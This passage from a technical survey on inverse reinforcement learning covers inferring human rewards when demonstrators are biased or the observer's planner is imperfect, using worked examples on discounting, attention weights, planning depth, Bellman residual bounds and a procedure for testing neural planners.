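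Fitting $\beta$ can help even though it describes neither bias, because it sets how much the observer trusts the behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. The observer ignores it completely at $\beta = 0$, so a low fitted value limits the damage from treating her as noisy.

Fitting $\beta$ failed for different reasons with different biases. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no candidate reward made a Boltzmann planner behave much like the person. With a discount of 0.1, the Boltzmann planner matched the person's behaviour closely, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the observer couldn't tell which one the person had.

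Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen displayed the value of each colour, so the observer knew which reward each person was pursuing. Demonstrating was deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding unless the person pressed a key. Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and tested the inference on the fifth. Fitting improved inference from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) but made no significant difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The difficult controls probably caused many of the errors in the demonstrations, so the study supports fitting $\beta$ to clumsiness more than to biases in planning.

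The improvement was clearest when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison ($p = 0.0001$). Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when $\beta$ is low, because a very random demonstrator can choose among many options that reveal little, while a comparison limits her to two picked by the observer. An observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ may therefore ask for the less informative kind of response and also misinterpret it.

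### Inferring what a driver overlooks

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer which kinds of object a person tends to overlook. They start from value-guided construal, a theory from cognitive science in which people plan with a simplified version of a scene (a construal), which they choose by weighing its usefulness against the effort of keeping it in mind. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have planned well using a construal that left out the ice.

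A construal $C$ is a subset of the objects in the scene. The person follows $\pi_C$, the policy that would be optimal if only those objects existed. The value of representing the scene this way is

$$\text{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$

where $V(s,\pi_C)$ is what that policy earns in the real scene, including any objects she has left out, and $|C|$ is the number of objects she keeps in mind. Banerjee and colleagues add a weight $\lambda_i$ for each kind of object, and the person picks a construal with probability

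$$\pi_\lambda(C|s) \propto \exp\Big[\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big]$$

where $\phi_i$ counts the objects of kind $i$ in the construal. Suppose that a plan which allows for an ice patch earns 90 and one which ignores it earns 80. Keeping the patch in mind costs 1, so noticing it is better by 9, and a driver with no bias notices it 99.99 per cent of the time. If her weight for ice is −10, the advantage becomes −1 and she notices it only 27 per cent of the time.

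The observer sees the driver's route $\zeta$ but not her construal, so the likelihood has to add up all the possibilities:

$$P(\zeta|\lambda) = \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C|s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t|s_t)$$

The best estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed routes most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on small grids, where they could compute every policy exactly. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. A car on ice slid sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the observer five routes from each driver in each of 25 scenarios.

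The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but had much more difficulty with the weight for parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the consequences of overlooking a parked car outweigh the bias. If overlooking the car would certainly cause a crash, the driver loses about 200 by doing so, because she incurs the penalty and never reaches the goal. Even a weight of −50 then leaves an advantage of 149 for noticing the car. She notices it at every weight in the range, so her route in that scene gives no information about the weight. The planner was already exact, so better planning could not have solved this.

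### Whether a reward can stand in for inattention

Standard IRL might still have described these drivers adequately by wrongly inferring that they liked ice. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues took 100 routes from one driver whose reward weights were −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. They gave standard IRL the true reward and let it add a bonus for crossing ice and another for crossing ice between cones. It could also fit $\beta$, the discount and a rate of completely random actions.

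Even the best fit was much noisier than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. The real driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. A bonus makes a driver seek out ice rather than be indifferent to it, as a driver who overlooks ice would be.

The test rules out only a few plausible bonuses. The log-probability reward described earlier could have matched the driver's choices in every cell, but it would be useless on another road, where the attention weights would still predict that she overlooks ice.

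### Attention in recorded traffic

To study more realistic driving, Banerjee and colleagues used the driving simulator GPUDrive and ten busy scenes from real traffic recordings published by the self-driving company Waymo. Exact planning was no longer practical, so they replaced it with a policy network already trained to drive by reinforcement learning. To predict what a driver would do if she noticed only one vehicle, they hid all the others from the network's input, so they didn't have to compute a new policy for each construal.

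They considered only construals that contain a single vehicle. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 such construals, compared with 32,768 subsets of vehicles. The observer estimated the value of each construal from 40 simulated drives, which took about an hour for all 166 construals in the ten scenes. Three weights described which vehicle a driver tends to notice, based on how far it lies from her direction of travel, how much its heading differs from hers, and whether the two vehicles are getting closer.

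The observer searched for the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the likelihood from the weights tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next. This search needs no gradients, so the network didn't have to be differentiable. The weights affect only which vehicle the driver notices, so the observer could run the network beforehand and reuse the results for every set of weights.

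Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and report that the method reliably recovered their weights. Each estimate used 80 nine-second drives (12 minutes of driving) and took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

Both driving experiments assumed that the observer knew the reward. An observer who doesn't know it can't tell whether a driver who crosses ice overlooked the ice or saw it and didn't mind the risk. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of the reward and the attention weights to future work.

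In the traffic study, the same network both generated the drivers' behaviour and served as the observer's planner. If the network brakes too late, so do the simulated drivers, and the observer's predictions are still right. The study therefore shows that the search can recover the weights when the observer's planner matches the drivers' exactly, but it couldn't show how planner error would affect the recovered weights. The recordings supplied only the other vehicles' movements, and Banerjee and colleagues call a test on human behaviour an important next step.

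Real drivers also look again, but a driver in the model chooses a construal at the start and keeps it for the whole drive, so she never notices a car she missed at first.

### Planning depth in human players

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modeled a different limitation, how far ahead people plan, using human data from two games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The adversarial method learns one reward and several policies trained to maximize it. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game, and uses a learned estimate of value for everything later. A small network determines the mix of policies in each situation. The model therefore has far more than a few parameters,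 though it still describes the bias in terms of planning depth.

| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions directly, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A single fixed depth produced more than half of the improvement in the crossing game but less than a third on the highway. Modelling depth changed the inferred reward less than it changed the predictions. The rewards inferred with and without it correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 in the two games, almost as highly as those from repeated runs of one method. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is closer to what the players wanted.

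Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred depth reflects anything about the players. On the highway, the change in a player's depth near another car correlated at 0.42 with a questionnaire score for impulsive behaviour, after adjusting for performance in the game. But that measure was only weakly reproducible when they retrained the model, so a parameter with a clear meaning can still be measured unreliably.

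### Compared with learning the whole planner

Fitting a few numbers takes much less data than learning a planner from nothing.

| What the observer fits | Data for each demonstrator | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality constant | 20 pieces of feedback with known rewards | Simulated people, and seven real ones |
| Three attention weights, small grids | 125 routes with a known reward | 1,000 simulated drivers |
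| Three attention weights, recorded traffic | 80 drives with a known reward | 215 simulated drivers |
| The whole planner (Algorithm 1) | 7,000 complete policies with known rewards | 12 simulated demonstrators |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and only Algorithm 1 and the study of the rationality constant inferred an unknown reward. Smaller sets of parameters are also easier to interpret and use. An assistant that learns that a driver overlooks ice can warn her about it, but it can't read what she overlooks directly from the weights of a neural planner.

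However, the observer can find only the biases on the list, and a good fit does not prove that the list is complete. For example, the earlier person with a constant discount of 0.5 chooses a later reward of 3.6 over an immediate reward of 1 in 69 per cent of choices when the delay is one step and 48 per cent when it is two. An observer who has listed only hyperbolic discounting finds that the fit keeps improving as $k$ and the later reward rise together. At $k = 10$ and a reward of 19.8, the predictions are already 69 and 49 per cent. That reward is more than five times too high, and the observer would not detect the error from a hundred choices at each delay.

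Adding constant discounting to the list would not settle the matter either, because both curves fit these choices almost equally well. A longer delay separates them slightly. With a three-step delay, she waits 37 per cent of the time and the hyperbolic curve predicts 41 per cent, but the observer would need several hundred choices to detect the difference.

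## Telling planner error from demonstrator bias

A planner's errors can be mistaken for a bias in the demonstrator. When an observer uses an inaccurate planner to fit a bias, the fitted bias partly compensates for the planner's errors. The predictions can then match the demonstrator's choices perfectly, even though both the planner and the fitted bias are wrong.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a person discounts by a constant factor of 0.5 per step and chooses Boltzmann-rationally with $\beta = 1$. The observer uses a neural planner with an adjustable discount $d$. The network values immediate rewards correctly, but it returns only 80 per cent of the correct value for a reward one step away and 50 per cent for a reward two steps away.

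The observer first fits $d$ on tasks with known rewards and a delay of one step. One is the earlier choice between 1 now and 2 after one step, where the demonstrator waits half the time because both options are worth 1 to her. The network values the later reward at $0.8 \times d \times 2$, and setting this equal to 1 gives $d = 0.625$. The observer therefore overestimates the demonstrator's patience.

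In a new one-step task with an unknown reward $y$, the network's value for waiting is $0.8 \times 0.625\,y = 0.5y$. Waiting is also worth $0.5y$ to the person, so the observer infers the right reward.

The errors no longer cancel when the reward is two steps away. A reward of 4 is then worth $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1$ to the person, and she again waits half the time instead of taking 1 now. To reproduce this, the observer solves

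$$0.5 \times 0.625^2 \times \hat y = 1$$

and gets $\hat y = 5.12$, which is 28 per cent too high. An assistant that could give her either this reward or 5 immediately would make the wrong choice. An exact planner fitted to the same tasks recovers a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 4.

The error appears only when the task changes. More one-step tasks would not reveal it, because the network already fits all of them perfectly.

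Even then, the observer may misread it. If the observer adds two-step tasks with known rewards, the network fits them only with a discount factor of 0.707. The person now seems to discount more steeply per step in the one-step tasks than in the two-step tasks, as a hyperbolic discounter does. In the hyperbolic formula $1/(1+kt)$, the one-step tasks give $k = 0.6$ and the two-step tasks give $k = 0.5$. These values are close enough that the observer might model the person as a hyperbolic discounter, even though the person discounts by a constant factor.

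### What a small Bellman residual guarantees

An observer can check a planner's values without knowing the correct ones by putting them into the Bellman equation. The difference between the two sides at a state is called the Bellman residual. If $V$ holds the exact values, $V_\phi$ the planner's values and $\delta(s)$ the residual at state $s$, Rawat and Rust give the bound

$$\max_s |V(s) - V_\phi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\max_s |\delta(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

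The bound holds because one exact pass of value iteration changes the planner's values by at most the largest residual and shrinks their largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its original size. The original error is therefore at most the residual plus $\gamma$ times the original error. A residual of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.1 at a discount of 0.9 and up to 1 at 0.99.

This check would have revealed the network's error in the example without any two-step tasks. For a reward of 4 one step away, the Bellman equation with a discount of 0.625 gives a value of 2.5. The network returns 2, so the size of the residual is 0.5.

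An error as large as the bound allows can be harmless. Adding 1 to every correct value at a discount of 0.99 produces a residual of exactly 0.01, but this constant shift does not change any choice if every action leads to another decision.

But errors that differ between states change choices. Suppose a person likes two jobs equally and must choose one to keep forever. A planner that overvalues the first job by 1 and undervalues the second by 1 also has a residual of only 0.01 at each job, but it predicts that she takes the first job 88 per cent of the time instead of half.

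The residual also shows how planner error enters the reward. Suppose the planner chooses by looking one step ahead with the correct transition probabilities and using $V_\phi$ for everything after that. Its values satisfy

$$V_\phi(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \delta(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V_\phi(s')\Big]$$

so they are the exact values for the reward $r + \delta$. The planner therefore makes the same choices for $r$ as an exact planner would make for $r + \delta$. If the person's true reward is $r^*$, the observer can match her behaviour perfectly with $r^* - \delta$. In the example of the jobs, this is an error of only 0.01 per step, but someone who keeps the job forever accumulates a discounted error of 1.

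The bound depends on the largest residual at any state, but training usually reduces an average over a sample of states. That average can be low even when the residual is large at a state the observer didn't sample. Rawat and Rust also cite a finding by Fujimoto and colleagues that Bellman error is a poor guide to value error when an algorithm learns from recorded data.

The residual is even less useful for a network that learned to plan from a biased demonstrator. A hyperbolic discounter's values don't satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, so a perfect imitation of her planning would have a large residual too.

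### How errors in the data reach the reward

The observer may also have the demonstrator's policy or the transition probabilities slightly wrong. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend a result by Metelli and colleagues to show how these errors affect the inferred reward. For a demonstrator who acts optimally over a fixed number of steps, they prove that some reward $\hat r$ that is compatible with the estimates satisfies

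$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \le A(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s)-\hat\pi(a|s)| + \sum_{s'}V(s')\,|T(s'|s,a)-\hat T(s'|s,a)|$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the best action, and hats mark the observer's estimates. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the observer estimates the chance of the better state at 55 per cent. The bound then allows an error of 0.5 in the reward, even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

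Longer tasks make the problem worse because future values can be larger. Lindner and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed when the observer samples every state, action and time step equally. The bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, prove a similar bound for discounted tasks:

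$$\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|S|\,\epsilon_T\,R_{\max}$$

where $\epsilon_T$ measures the error in the transition probabilities and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a discount of 0.9, 100 states, a transition error of 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 9. It is too loose to rule out any reward in that range. It does show which factors can make the error worse, and in simulations Zhan and colleagues found that the loss in performance grew roughly in proportion to the transition error.

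These bounds are consistent with the proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small transition error does not guarantee a small reward error. Lindner and colleagues prove only that some reward close to the true one fits the estimates. Many other rewards fit equally well, and the observer may choose one that is far from the true reward.

A similar gap affects the discount factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that almost any planner with a slightly wrong discount factor can fail to recover exactly the right optimal policies, but presumed that the recovered policies would at least be similar to the right ones. Skalse and Abate later proved that, in the worst case, even this similarity is not guaranteed.

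*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives two conditions under which an assistant can safely plan with an inferred reward. First, some near-optimal policy must earn nearly the same under the inferred reward as under the true one. Second, the inferred reward must not exceed the true reward for any action. Without the second condition, the assistant could abandon a good plan to reach an overrated square that the demonstrator never visited. The estimate of 5.12 for a reward of 4 violates this condition.

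### Why a shorter horizon can fit better

A fitted discount can also be wrong because the observer has too little data. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that assuming a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's often gives better predictions of her actions.

They bound the loss from following the policy that the observer infers, measured with the true reward and discount. Let $h = 1/(1-\hat\gamma)$ be the horizon that the observer assumes, where $\hat\gamma$ is the assumed discount, and let $h_0$ be the true horizon on the same scale. If rewards are at most 1, the bound simplifies to

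$$\text{loss} \le 2c\,h^2 + (h_0 - h)$$

where $c$ falls in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The first term is the error from inferring a reward with limited data, and it grows with the assumed horizon. The second is the cost of ignoring the more distant future, and it disappears when the assumed horizon is correct.

If $c$ is held fixed as the horizon changes, the bound is lowest at $h = 1/(4c)$. When $c$ is 0.05, this is a horizon of 5, or a discount of 0.8. Four times as much data halves $c$ and raises the best horizon to 10, or a discount of 0.9. But if the true discount is 0.99, the bound is 97.5 at the first horizon and 95 at the second, and no policy can lose more than 100. The bound helps explain why a shorter horizon might work better, but it is too loose to use for choosing one.

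$c$ also increases with the number of policies that could be optimal under the assumed horizon. Xu and colleagues prove that this number grows with the horizon, starting from a single policy when future rewards count for nothing. This starting point requires all the candidate rewards to agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Otherwise, a person with no foresight could follow any policy, because her reward could favor whichever actions she takes.

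Xu and colleagues tested the idea with two standard IRL methods on four kinds of grid task, with ten random environments for each. The true discount was 0.99, but the discount that best reproduced the expert's actions was lower for every task and amount of data. They could also find a good discount by cross-validation, fitting the reward to 80 per cent of the data and checking predictions on the rest.

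The best discount was high when data was very scarce, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again, whereas the formula above suggests that it simply rises with more data. Xu and colleagues explain that with hardly any data, a long horizon helps the observer infer what the expert would do in nearby states that the data doesn't cover.

Their experiments counted the states in which the inferred policy chose a different action from the expert's, but did not evaluate the inferred reward. The results therefore support using a shorter horizon to predict actions, but the wrong discount can still harm reward inference in the way described earlier.

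An observer who treats the best-fitting discount as a fact about the person could conclude that the person is short-sighted when the data is merely limited. Refitting with different amounts of data can help distinguish the two. The person's bias stays the same as the observer collects more data, so a fitted discount that keeps changing is at least partly a result of the sample size.

### Whether any result covers a learned planner

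No published theorem appears to bound the reward error when an observer trains a neural planner on a demonstrator's behaviour, freezes it and then infers rewards through it.

The closest results concern networks that estimate values during the search for a reward. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) explicitly accounts for error in the soft $Q$ values in its convergence proof. This is useful for planner error because an error of at most $\epsilon$ in every action's value changes the logarithm of each choice probability by at most $2\epsilon$. However, the observer still has to know $\epsilon$.

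Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, do not assume that the values are accurate at every update. In one version of their method, the value network trains for one step longer each time the reward changes. In another, it takes one step per update but learns faster than the reward. They prove that the second version gets within $\epsilon$ of the best-fitting reward in a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error can take 256 times as many steps.

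The proof applies to very wide two-layer networks. It also assumes that the network keeps learning from the Bellman equation as the reward changes, which reduces the network's error during the search. A frozen planner doesn't get this correction. The best-fitting reward is also not necessarily the true one.

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers a learned planner in principle, because it allows the planner to be any function from rewards to policies. If the network's policy for one reward is the same as the demonstrator's policy for another, the two rewards must be close. The network must also be able to return every policy that the demonstrator might follow. A value iteration network with three passes fails this second requirement if only goals can have rewards, because it can't return a policy of walking straight to a goal ten cells away. But the observer would have to know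 a network's policy for every possible reward to confirm that it meets the first requirement.

Other theoretical work studies imperfect demonstrators instead of imperfect planners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a less skilled demonstrator can help narrow down the reward if the observer knows the most she could be losing. Suppose a professional driver takes one road and an amateur takes another, and the observer knows that the amateur loses at most 0.2 by her choice. The professional's road is then better than the amateur's by between 0 and 0.2. Knowing this limit doesn't help if both drivers take the same road, and the calculation still assumes exact planning.

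### A procedure for testing the planner

Since no theorem guarantees the result, the observer has to test the planner directly:

1. Infer a known reward from simulated optimal behaviour.
2. Replace the neural planner with an exact one on small maps.
3. Vary the number of planning iterations.
4. Change the layout and infer the reward again.
5. Score the inferred reward separately from the predicted actions.

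**Simulated optimal behaviour.** A simulated demonstrator who plans optimally has no bias, so any error in the inferred reward must have another cause. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.9, and the observer gives the network from the two-step example the same discount. When the true reward is 2, the network infers 2.5 if the reward is one step away and 4 if it is two steps away. The discount must stay fixed in this test because fitting it would hide the one-step error again.

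If the inferred reward is wrong, the observer can compare how well it and the true reward fit the behaviour under the same planner. If the true reward fits better, the search for a reward failed. If it fits worse, either the planner is inaccurate or the sample is too small, and repeating the comparison with a larger sample will show which. If both fit equally well, the behaviour doesn't contain enough information to choose between the two rewards.

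Passing this test shows only that the network can imitate optimal planning. If the observer then trains the network on a real demonstrator, its weights change and it may become less accurate. The observer should therefore repeat the test with simulated demonstrators that have the biases the real one might have.

On small maps, the observer can infer rewards from the same behaviour with both an exact planner and the neural planner. If the results differ, the neural planner is probably inaccurate. If they agree but the inferred reward is wrong, the observer's model of the demonstrator is probably wrong. The observer then has to decide which bias to add to that model, and can't determine this from behaviour alone.

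The exact and neural planners must use the same assumptions about discounting and noise. The 2019 comparison of noisy demonstrators was hard to interpret partly because the exact planner treated noise differently. The maps also need long routes to reveal errors that grow with distance. A corridor of 27 cells is easy to solve exactly, and its 26-move route is the same length as the shortest route between opposite corners of an empty 14-by-14 grid.

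**The number of iterations.** A person's reward doesn't depend on how many passes the observer's planner makes. In the earlier game of staying or leaving, someone who stays 90 per cent of the time has a reward of 0.125 for staying. An observer who stops soft value iteration early gets a different answer:

| Passes, starting from zero | Inferred reward for staying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
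| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| Until the values converge | 0.125 |

If the inferred reward keeps changing as the observer adds passes, the planner hasn't looked far enough ahead. If the reward levels off, the number of passes is probably sufficient, but the network may have other errors. For example, the weights that gave 80 and 50 per cent of the correct values could do so at any number of passes.

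A neural planner usually needs retraining for each number of passes. Extra passes can also make training less reliable, so the observer should train several copies from different random weights at each setting. If copies with the same number of passes give results that differ as much as those from copies with different numbers, the problem is in the training.

Sometimes a small number of passes gives the best predictions because the person really looks only a few steps ahead. In that case, an exact planner with the same limit should predict her equally well, and the best limit should stay about the same as the observer adds data.

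**A new layout.** Moving a café further away doesn't change how much a person likes it, so the inferred reward should stay the same. If it changes, either planner error or a wrong model of the person could be responsible. Comparing the neural planner with exact ones helps to separate the two. Suppose the café is worth 4 and the person discounts at 0.5:

| Planner | Café one step away | Café two steps away | Cause of the error |
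|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, discount 0.5 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Neural, fitted discount 0.625 | 4 | 5.12 | Planner error |
| Exact, discount 0.9 | 2.22 | 1.23 | Misspecification |

The new layout has to change something the planner might have wrong. Moving the café to another square one step away would not reveal the neural planner's error. The observer should vary distances, walls and the chance that a move fails, one at a time, so the cause is easier to find.

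The 2019 experiments showed that good predictions of a person's actions don't guarantee that the inferred reward is right. When the observer knows the true reward, they can check the inferred one separately with the reward score from those experiments. If the predictions are good but the reward score is poor, errors in the planner and the reward are probably cancelling out. If the reward score is good but the predictions are poor, the reward may still be useful, and the observer should look for a mistake in the model of the person's noise.

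The numerical distance between two rewards is a poor substitute for this score. Rewards of 100 for the café and 0 for the park are far from rewards of 1 and 0, but both rank the café first. Rewards of 0.01 and 0 are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but they rank the places in opposite orders.

STARC, the 0-to-1 distance that Skalse and Abate use, avoids this problem. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how that reward ranks policies, scales what remains to the same size, and takes half the distance between the two results. Unlike the score from a single plan, STARC reflects how the inferred reward ranks every policy, including those that would matter only if the best route closed.
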